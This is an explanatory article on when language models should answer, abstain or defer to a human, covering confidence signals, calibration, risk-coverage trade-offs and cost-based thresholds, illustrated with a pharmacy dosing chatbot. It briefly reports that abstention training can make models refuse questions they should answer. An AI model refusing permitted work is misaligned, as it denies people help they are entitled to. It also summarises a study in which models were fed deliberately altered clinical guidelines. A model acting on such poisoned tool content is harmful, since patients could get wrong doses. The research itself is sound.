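# How human feedback can set when a language model answers and when it defers

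## Answering, abstaining and deferring: the basic ideas

A chatbot built on a large language model will by default answer almost any question, including ones it is likely to get wrong. With selective answering, the system declines some questions or passes them to a person. Human feedback, meaning people's judgements of what the model has written, helps determine which questions the system answers. Engineers first worked out selective answering in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters.

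### A question about a dose

Suppose a patient with weak kidneys asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much of a drug to take. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so the safe dose depends on how well they work. The chatbot can state a dose, say it can't advise, or send the question to a pharmacist to answer. Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* that patients increasingly take health questions to chatbots. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* scored chatbots on this task using data from real geriatric patients, and the quality scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot. Quality fell and potential harm rose as kidney function declined and the number of medicines grew. A pharmacy that handled all dosing questions the same way would therefore either send its pharmacists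 easy questions or leave the hardest cases to the chatbot.

The outcome to avoid is a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the term only for plausible but false statements, while *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also counts fluent but unsupported content. Under the wider definition, an invented drug dose that happens to be right is still a hallucination, but a test that compares answers with a key will mark it correct.

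A model abstains when it declines to answer and no one else takes over the question. It defers, or escalates, when it passes the case to a person who decides it. The two can look alike to a patient. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, a test of several models on clinical pharmacology, Gemini Advanced 2.0 often avoided a specific answer and cited the risk of following a treatment without consulting a physician. This is abstention, because the reply mentions a physician but no physician receives the question.

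A model may have reasons to abstain that have little to do with accuracy. *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), sorts the reasons for abstaining into three groups: the question has no answer or lacks context, the model is not confident enough in its response, or the question or response conflicts with human values. A model that refuses to help someone poison a neighbour abstains for the third reason, even if it could answer accurately. Wen and colleagues point out that confidence is a poor guide to whether a request is acceptable, or even answerable. Confidence is the right kind of measure for the second reason, which concerns the chance that the model's answer is wrong.

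A confidence score is a number meant to be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. It may come from the model's word probabilities, from asking the model to rate its confidence, or from checking whether repeated answers agree. If the score is below a set threshold, the system does not answer on its own. Scores are calibrated when they match observed accuracy, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

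Ordinary software outside the model can compare the score with the threshold, or the prompt can instruct the model to do it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment with the second method. Models were prompted to rate silently, from 0 to 100, the probability that their answer to a multiple-choice question was correct, and to abstain if the figure fell below a stated threshold. In one version, the model abstained by printing the number 5, which stood for a request for help from an all-knowing model. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, the open model Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80, and on only 34.4% above that. Of 20 reworded prompts, 13 produced abstention rates over 80% at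 a threshold of 100, where a model that followed the instruction would hardly ever answer. Someone therefore has to check that a model follows a threshold written into its prompt.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage and risk describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those questions. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the standard formal definitions. If *g* is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it does not, coverage is the average of *g*, and risk is the average of error × *g*, divided by coverage.

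A model might get 80 of 100 questions right. If its operator lets it answer only the 70 questions where its confidence score is highest, it might get 66 of those right.

| | Answers everything | Answers its 70 most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 80 | 66 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 4 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Risk | 20% | 5.7% |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 0 | 16 |

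Risk falls by more than two thirds, but the model would have answered 14 of the other 30 questions correctly. If the system abstains on those 30, the 14 correct answers are lost. If it defers them to a pharmacist, the 14 are cases of over-deferral, meaning cases passed on that the model would have handled correctly, and they take up the pharmacist's time. Deferral raises the total number of correct answers only if the pharmacist gets at least 15 of the 30 right. If the pharmacist gets 27 right, the pair reaches 93 correct answers. But questions that are hard for the model may be hard for people too, and if the pharmacist gets only 15 right, the pair reaches 81, one more than the model alone, after thirty consultations.

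Each threshold gives one value for coverage and one for risk. Raising the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical. At full coverage, the example model has a risk of 20%. As the threshold rises, it withholds its least confident answers first, and at 70% coverage its risk has fallen to 5.7%. If the confidence score were random, the curve would stay flat at 20%, because withholding answers at random removes right and wrong ones in proportion. If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the risk would drop to zero at 80% coverage and stay there. Real curves run between these two. Only the order in which a score ranks the answers affects the curve's shape, so a badly calibrated score can still be useful.

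Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the trade-off between risk and coverage for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They checked its answers against the labels that came with the image collection. When the network answered on every image, it was wrong on about 6.5%. Tuned for a risk of no more than 5%, it answered on 96% of a held-out test set; for 2%, it answered on 85%; for 1%, 79%. On ImageNet, a harder collection, they compared two confidence scores at 60% coverage. The error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other, so the choice of score alone can double the risk.

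El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that demanding zero risk with certainty can push a system to the left end of the curve, where coverage is zero. Even for simple linear classifiers, some distributions of data force it to reject everything. An operator therefore has to choose a point between the two ends. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The operator can set the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, which would suit a pharmacy with a safety standard to meet, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk, which would suit a pharmacy whose staff can take a limited number of calls a day.

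Language models show the same trade-off. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with an answer key. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave no specific answer to 52% of questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model therefore had a coverage of 48% and a risk of about 54%, compared with 99% and 76% for the older one. These are separate models, not two points on one curve, but the comparison shows why accuracy alone misleads, since o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy while giving nearly three times as many wrong answers.

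*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and was made to abstain if they were not. The reported scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro went from 71% right and 28% wrong to 61% right and 9% wrong, losing ten correct answers per hundred questions but avoiding nineteen false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 lost three correct answers and avoided ten false ones. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does, which can't be measured with an answer key.

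### The feedback loop

In the pharmacy example, the model drafts an answer and the system attaches a score. A rule compares the score with the threshold and sends either the draft to the patient or the question to a pharmacist. Pharmacists review some of the outputs, and their verdicts can be used either to move the threshold or to train the model. Moving the threshold changes which questions the system answers but not the answers themselves. Training changes the model and also its scores, so the old threshold may no longer keep the risk at the same level, and someone has to measure it again.

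Before a model is used, someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai and colleagues observe that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attaches no numbers to these outcomes. No single set of numbers would fit every case, because an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that people can put a number on the harm of some errors, and give the example of a car's autopilot handing back control. They prefer to have the user name a tolerable error rate, which is also a human judgement. A confidence target expresses that judgement as the minimum accuracy that a user or operator requires of the answers given.

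The operator then needs to know how accurate outputs with a given score are. Reviewers mark a sample of outputs as right or wrong, and the operator uses this calibration set to choose the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv used roughly 5,000 labelled images for the ten-class network. A pharmacy would have to pay professionals to read the answers.

Once the system is running, people get more feedback on some of its decisions than on others. A pharmacist sees the questions that the system deferred and can give the right answers. Answers that went straight to patients get feedback only if a patient complains or falls ill, and a patient who took a slightly wrong dose may never find out. This is called selective feedback, because what people learn about the system depends on what it did with each question. The usual remedy is an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random for human review regardless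 of how confident the system was.

Human judgements can also be used to train the model itself. One method described in a survey by Wen and colleagues replaces a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and trains the model further on the result, which improves abstention. Other studies in the survey found that similar training can make models so cautious that they refuse questions they should answer.

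The person who receives a deferred case makes the final decision. The system's accuracy therefore depends partly on that person's accuracy, as the arithmetic of the 30 questions showed. Their decisions also provide data about which cases people handle well.

Published experiments often replace the human reviewer with a benchmark's answer key or a second language model. Wen and colleagues report that strong models used as judges agree well with humans but are expensive and slow. These substitutes can establish whether a date or a name is correct, but they are much weaker evidence of how a pharmacist would rate an accurate dosing answer that omits a warning.

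### From the reject option to learning to defer

The loop joins two lines of research that began separately, the older of which comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1957) treated the reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns weights to errors, rejections (characters the machine leaves unnamed) and correct readings, then looks for the system with the best expected result. In 1970 Chow published the optimum rule for rejection and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Both assume that the designer knows the underlying probabilities, which in practice nobody does. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) starts its history of the field with the 1970 paper.

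Engineers used the trade-off long before it had its present name. In a test of character recognisers by NIST, the US standards institute, entrants could supply a confidence between 0 and 1 for every image. The organisers rejected images in order of confidence and plotted error against rejection, which gives the risk-coverage curve with the coverage axis reversed. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a general theory of the subject in 2010 under the name selective classification, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

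None of this work considers what happens to a case after the model rejects it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that in medicine or bail hearings a person has to decide every rejected case, and that people have weaknesses of their own. Their example is a model for detecting melanoma that is unreliable on the non-pigmented form. The older approach would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, though, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest. Madras and colleagues called this learning to defer, and proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. They reported gains in accuracy or fairness for the whole system, but only tested it with simulated decision-makers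 (one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the objective in a form that is easy to state. The system errs when the model answers and is wrong, or when it defers and the expert is wrong. To minimise the sum, it should defer on a case *x* whenever

P(model's best answer is correct | *x*) ≤ P(expert is correct | *x*).

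The system replaces the fixed threshold with an estimate of how well the expert does on cases like the current one. It learns this estimate from a record of the expert's past decisions. In training, "defer" is one more output alongside the ordinary labels, and the training objective favours it on examples that the expert got right.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model first and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards can fail. For example, an expert might be perfect on the larger of two patient groups, while the model is so simple that it can only draw one straight line through the data. If the model is trained alone, it has to fit both groups with that line and fits neither well. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to specialise in the smaller group, with the expert handling the larger. Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used mostly synthetic experts,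 along with human labels for one set of images. Later work extended the method to several experts with different strengths, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists versions for predicting quantities and for deferring to a population of experts.

These systems mostly choose from a short list of labels, so comparing the model's choice with the correct label shows whether it was right. A chatbot's reply about a dose may be a paragraph that gives the correct amount, the wrong interval between doses and a warning that applies to another drug. A reviewer has to decide whether to count that reply as correct or as an error before anyone can compute a risk.

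## Confidence signals and how well they track correctness

A threshold keeps wrong answers from patients only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Some signals used to compute the score separate the two better than others.

### How each signal is computed

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, then picks one. The simplest confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. For an answer of *G* tokens:

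score = (1/*G*) × Σ log *p*(token)

Suppose a model writes an eight-token reply, with a probability of 0.99 on seven tokens and 0.4 on the dose. The average log-probability, converted back to a probability, is 0.88, which hides the model's doubt about the dose. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, also compute the lowest top-token probability in the answer, which would be 0.4 here, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. All these scores mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording, because a model may hesitate between "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" while being sure of the dose. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, could use them for an open Qwen model but not for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet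 4.5.

Any model can state its confidence in words or numbers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask models for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer. They tell the models in the prompt that 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess among four options. They caution that the number may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

For the score called P(True), the engineer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets out for medical questions:

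P(True) = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the P(True) score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Without access to the probabilities, the engineer has to ask the model for an estimate in text, which makes P(True) a kind of stated confidence.

Self-consistency, or agreement among repeated samples, is a confidence signal that requires no access to the model's internals. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. This works well for multiple-choice letters and final numbers, but free-text answers are harder to compare because two sentences can give the same answer, such as a dose, in different words.

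Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The method adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy over the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers ten times. Six answers recommend 250 mg twice a day, in three different wordings used twice each. Three recommend 500 mg once a day, all in the same wording, and one recommends 500 mg twice a day. If every sample counts equally, the entropy is 1.56 over wordings but 0.90 over meanings. The entropy over meanings would be zero if all ten answers agreed, even on a wrong dose, so neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect an error that the model makes consistently.

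A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The usual choice is logistic regression. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

*p*(correct) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To find the weights *w* and the constant *b*, the engineer collects a sample of the model's answers, has each marked right or wrong, and fits the probe to the marks. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) fits one on 70% of a question set, then tests it on the remaining 30% and on a different set.

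A probe learns to detect only what its training labels distinguish. Goel and colleagues trained probes on small open models to detect whether someone had inserted a false result into an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. The probes did this almost perfectly but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. A pharmacy that wants a probe for wrong doses therefore needs pharmacists to label the model's actual dosing answers as right or wrong.

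| Signal | Access to the model | Extra text generated | Labels needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | None | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | None |
| P(True) | Probabilities | One short reply | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several full answers | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, if samples count equally | Several full answers, plus comparisons | None |
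| Probe | Activations | None | Answers marked right or wrong |

Every signal still needs a calibration set before an operator can choose a threshold for it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated score can still be poor at discrimination, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

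ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average score in bin − accuracy in bin|

The result is zero for a perfectly calibrated score, though it depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the bins.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

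The model from the earlier example, which gets 80 of 100 questions right, shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| | Constant score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 80 right answers | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Score on the 20 wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effect of the best threshold | Answers all 100 or none | Answers the 80 right ones and defers the rest |

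The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral because it is the same for every answer. The overconfident score is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.97 would separate all the right answers from the wrong ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) considers a version of the constant-score example in which every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours. A reviewer would quickly spot this pattern, but it can't be detected from the score.

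ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident when forecasting its own success on open mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures before it tried. The estimates averaged 0.617, but the model resolved only nine conjectures (10.3%), with proofs checked by software. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The estimates still tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and the estimates were forecasts of success, not ratings of finished answers.

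Calibration still matters when someone has to read the score as a probability, as in an instruction to answer only when at least 95% sure or in Mozannar and Sontag's comparison of the model with the expert.

### Repairing a score with labelled outcomes

An engineer can also use the marks in a calibration set to improve a badly calibrated score. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve, σ(*as* + *b*), to the marked answers, where *s* is the original score. A fairly small sample may be enough because only *a* and *b* have to be estimated, but the true relation between score and correctness may not follow that shape.

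Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises, and fits the best step function that meets this condition. Suppose reviewers mark 100 answers at each of three scores and find that 60% are right at 0.7, 56% at 0.8, and 85% at 0.9. Accuracy falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives both a new score of 0.58, while 0.9 becomes 0.85.

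Platt scaling and isotonic regression change the scores but largely keep their order. Dey and colleagues note that a strictly increasing map, such as Platt scaling with a positive *a*, leaves AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did between 0.7 and 0.8. A tie may slightly raise or lower AUROC, and the threshold can no longer treat the tied answers differently.

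Dey and colleagues also show this algebraically. They split a score's average squared error into three parts: randomness in the outcomes, information that the score lacks, and error in the values it assigns. Recalibration can reduce only the error in the values. If every answer scores 0.9 and 80% are right, the squared error averages 0.17. Lowering every score to 0.8 reduces it to 0.16. If the wrong answers are exactly those that confuse minutes with hours, all of the remaining 0.16 comes from missing information. The system needs another input, such as the type of question, to remove that error.

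A low ECE after recalibration can therefore mislead. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that some methods fitted on labelled answers reached an ECE near zero by flattening the scores towards a constant, which can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Recalibration also depends on where the labels came from. A curve that a pharmacy fits on questions about common painkillers may not hold for questions about patients with failing kidneys.

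### Which signals separate right from wrong

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared confidence signals on three open models and three sets of factual questions, with another language model marking the answers. They set the thresholds so that every signal withheld the same number of answers. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using average token probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. After they trained the models further for accuracy, the signals that use no labels often became worse at ranking answers, especially on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted to the new model was less affected, but refitting it required a new set of marked answers.

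Semantic entropy's advantage doesn't carry over to every task. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tested whether signals could identify the maths problems that Qwen3-4B was able to solve, as judged by an answer key. They used macro F1, which averages performance on the problems the model should keep and those it should pass on, with a maximum of 1. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy scored 0.75. Sampling five answers gained almost nothing here, perhaps because a numerical answer has few alternative wordings. Untrained signals read before the model attempted an answer scored at most 0.57.

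Signals did much worse when the question was faulty. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested models on 2,079 questions about images and long documents, and altered 45% of them so that the evidence no longer supported an answer, such as by masking part of a chart. The correct answers came from the benchmarks' answer keys, and three people checked a sample of the altered questions. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a correlation between the right decision and the one made, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

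| Signal | Image questions | Document questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.113 | 0.368 |
| P(True) | 0.111 | 0.119 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | −0.109 | 0.083 |

Token probabilities, available only for the Qwen model, did no better than abstaining on everything. Even these figures are optimistic, because Madhusudhan and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they tested it on. Claude's stated confidence on the image questions was so uniformly high that the best threshold flagged only 14 of the 253 unanswerable ones. Prompting the model to identify the available evidence before answering did better on images, scoring 0.334. These results are consistent with Wen and colleagues' warning about unanswerable questions.

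### Stated confidence in clinical and frontier tests

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, so its weaknesses matter most in practice. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 clinical cases, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one deliberate change, such as a wrong dose or a missing drug warning. Physicians reviewed the cases and the changes, so the right choice was known in advance. The models chose the genuine excerpt in 59.4% of 10,500 decisions.

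The models' stated confidence averaged 0.747 when they were right and 0.654 when they were wrong. The standard deviation within each group was nearly 0.3, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.59. According to the study's results section, the models made 35.5% of their wrong choices at a confidence of 0.90 or more (its discussion gives 44.3%), so deferring only below 0.90 would have let all of those through. The models also differed widely. GPT-4.1-Nano made 85.1% of its wrong choices at 0.90 or more, while GPT-4.1 was significantly more confident when it was right.

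More capable models are better calibrated on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and one human volunteer with internet access scored 0.053. On proof exercises, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by 0.008, which would make that level a usable signal for when to answer without deferring.

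Other tests of frontier models in 2026 were less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gave a question-answering test to models from six laboratories and reports that 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%, had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100, which leaves a narrow range in which to set a useful threshold. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could tell a teenager's writing from other answers. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

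Confidence scores can also be too low. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 who wrote anonymous texts and checked its guesses against the real names. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. An operator who took the stated confidence literally and had the model defer whenever it was below 80% could defer many correct answers.

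A model's confidence can be too high in one version and too low in the next. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated their own scores on programming tasks graded by hidden software tests. Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated its score by about 20 percentage points on average, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. A threshold tuned to the older model's stated confidence would be wrong for the newer one.

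## How the cost of a mistake fixes the certainty required

If the scores can be read as probabilities, an operator can calculate a threshold for answering from the harm done by a wrong answer and the cost of a review. This calculation is called Chow's rule, after *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

### Chow's rule

Let *E* be the cost of a wrong answer, *R* the cost of a review, and *q* the probability that the model's answer is right. Assume for now that right answers cost nothing and reviewers are always right. Answering then costs *E*(1 − *q*) on average, and deferring costs *R*. The model should answer when *E*(1 − *q*) is less than *R*, which is the same as

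*q* > 1 − *R*/*E*.

If a pharmacist's review costs $5, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| $500 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| $50,000 | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs no more than a review, the threshold is zero or below, and the model should never defer. If reviewers also make mistakes, the probability that the reviewer is right replaces the 1 in the formula, as in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026).

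DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost when the model's confidence is calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in the confidence raises the cost. A model that overstates its chance of being right by 0.01 behaves as if its threshold were 0.01 lower. This hardly matters when errors cost $20, because the model might answer a question at an expected cost of $5.20 when deferring would have cost $5. When errors cost $50,000, the same bias can lead the model to answer a question with a 1% chance of being wrong, at an expected cost of $500, instead of deferring for $5.

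### Why no available score supports a threshold of 0.9999

Chow's rule requires only which side of the threshold an answer's probability falls on, not the exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

A threshold of 0.9999 is too strict for current confidence measures, because the system would have to distinguish answers that are wrong once in 10,000 times from answers that are wrong once in 1,000. Confidence stated as a whole number goes from 99 to 100, and agreement among ten samples goes from 0.9 to 1. Token probabilities have more decimal places, but nobody has shown that they are accurate to the fourth one. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared the probabilities stated by 14 frontier models with human raters' majority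 verdicts on whether online comments were toxic. The lowest expected calibration error was about 0.05, a rough figure because the test used only 56 comments. On proof exercises, GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.008 at its highest confidence level, which is still 80 times the error rate that the threshold allows.

Checking such a score would also be expensive. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen answers, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.01%, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a mistake, which would cost $150,000 at $5 per answer.

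In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) prefer to replace Chow's rule when scores only estimate the true probabilities, using a threshold set from the rates of right and wrong decisions observed on examples. This works for errors that cost $20 or $500, if the operator can afford enough reviews. If a mistake on a type of question could cost $50,000, it is safer to ignore the score and send every question of that type to a person.

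### Different costs within one domain

A pharmacy's chatbot may answer questions about both appointments and doses. A wrong appointment time might waste a $20 trip, while a wrong dose might put someone in hospital. If the chatbot used a single confidence threshold of 0.99 for all "medical" questions, it would defer appointment questions that it gets right 98% of the time, yet still answer dose questions with a nearly 1% chance of being wrong.

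*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies from case to case. In the pharmacy, the system could look up *E* for the type of question and compare *E*(1 − *q*) with *R*. Hendrickx and colleagues instead describe setting several local thresholds, which gives finer control but requires more data. Both methods require sorting the questions first, and a dosing question filed under appointments would get the wrong threshold.

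One answer can also be wrong in several ways. Suppose a dosing answer has a 1% chance of naming a slightly wrong time of day, which would cost $20, and a 0.1% chance of recommending ten times the right dose, which would cost $50,000. The answer is 98.9% likely to be right, but its expected cost is $0.20 + $50 = $50.20, ten times the price of a review. You can't see this from a single confidence score, because it combines the chances of the small error and the large one.

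The figure for *E* should also reflect whether a mistake can be reversed and how likely someone is to notice it in time. A receptionist can correct a wrong appointment time with a phone call, but no one can undo a dose that a patient has already swallowed.

Deferral can also harm the patient by making them wait. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put separate prices on errors and delay. In their illustration, an error in a hospital's medical notes costs more than $100, and a minute's delay perhaps $1. For an online shop's search engine, an error costs about $1, but an extra tenth of a second drives customers away. If waiting for a pharmacist does the patient harm valued at *D*, the threshold becomes 1 − (*R* + *D*)/*E*. With an error cost *E* of $500 and a review cost *R* of $5, a delay that does $45 of harm lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90. Because the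 wait depends on how many cases are already in line, some systems adjust the threshold to the length of the review queue.

In an emergency, waiting may be as harmful as a wrong answer, and under the formula the model would then never defer. A fixed reply that tells the patient to call an ambulance is better than either answering or deferring, but the rule can't select that reply unless someone has included it as an option.

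### A second threshold for abstaining

Some questions aren't worth sending to a reviewer because the reviewer can't answer them either. For example, a patient might ask how well a drug still in trials will work for them, and no pharmacist knows that.

Let *A* be the cost of leaving a question unanswered, and *s* the probability that the reviewer can settle it. Abstaining costs *A*. Deferring costs *R* for the review, plus *A*(1 − *s*) for the chance that the question remains unanswered anyway. Deferring is cheaper when

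*s* > *R*/*A*.

If a review costs $5 and an unanswered question costs $20, the model should defer rather than abstain only when the pharmacist has a better than 25% chance of settling the question. The confidence it needs to answer depends on which of those two options is cheaper. If a wrong answer costs $500 and the pharmacist has a 90% chance of settling the question, deferring has an expected cost of $7, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.986. If the pharmacist's chance is 10%, the expected cost of deferring rises to $23, so the model should abstain at $20 unless its confidence is above 0.96.

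The second threshold, which separates deferring from abstaining, should apply to an estimate of the reviewer's chance of success. A simpler design would apply both thresholds to the model's confidence, for example by answering above 0.99, deferring between 0.30 and 0.99, and abstaining below 0.30. This makes sense only if the questions that are hardest for the model are also the hardest for the pharmacist. Madras and colleagues' work on learning to defer gives a reason to doubt that, since a person may be especially good at cases where the model is weak. A model might have very low confidence about a rare drug interaction that a specialist pharmacist deals with every week. Zellinger and Thomson's framework includes a penalty for abstention, but it covers both questions sent to an expert and questions left unanswered, so it can't be used to choose between the two.

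### Where the costs come from

The simplest way to get a figure for *E* is to ask an expert. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the amount that the organization running the system would pay to avoid it. Few people can name that amount offhand, so Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume an average payout of $500,000, and their other assumptions imply that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim. The result is $333 per error, though they also describe the price as about $1,000. With a $5 review, the threshold would be 0.985 for the lower figure and 0.995 for the higher one, so the choice changes the acceptable error rate by a factor of three. The larger problem is that malpractice payouts measure the cost to doctors and their insurers, so the estimate assigns no cost to the other 1,499 errors, however badly they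 hurt the patients.

The operator could instead infer the cost from what people do. If pharmacists approve drafts scored above 0.95 without checking them and look up the rest, they are acting as if an error costs 20 times as much as a check. But a pharmacist with a long queue will approve more drafts, which lowers the inferred cost of an error even if errors do as much harm as before. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, has the same effect. The inference also works only if pharmacists read a score of 0.95 as a 5% chance of error.

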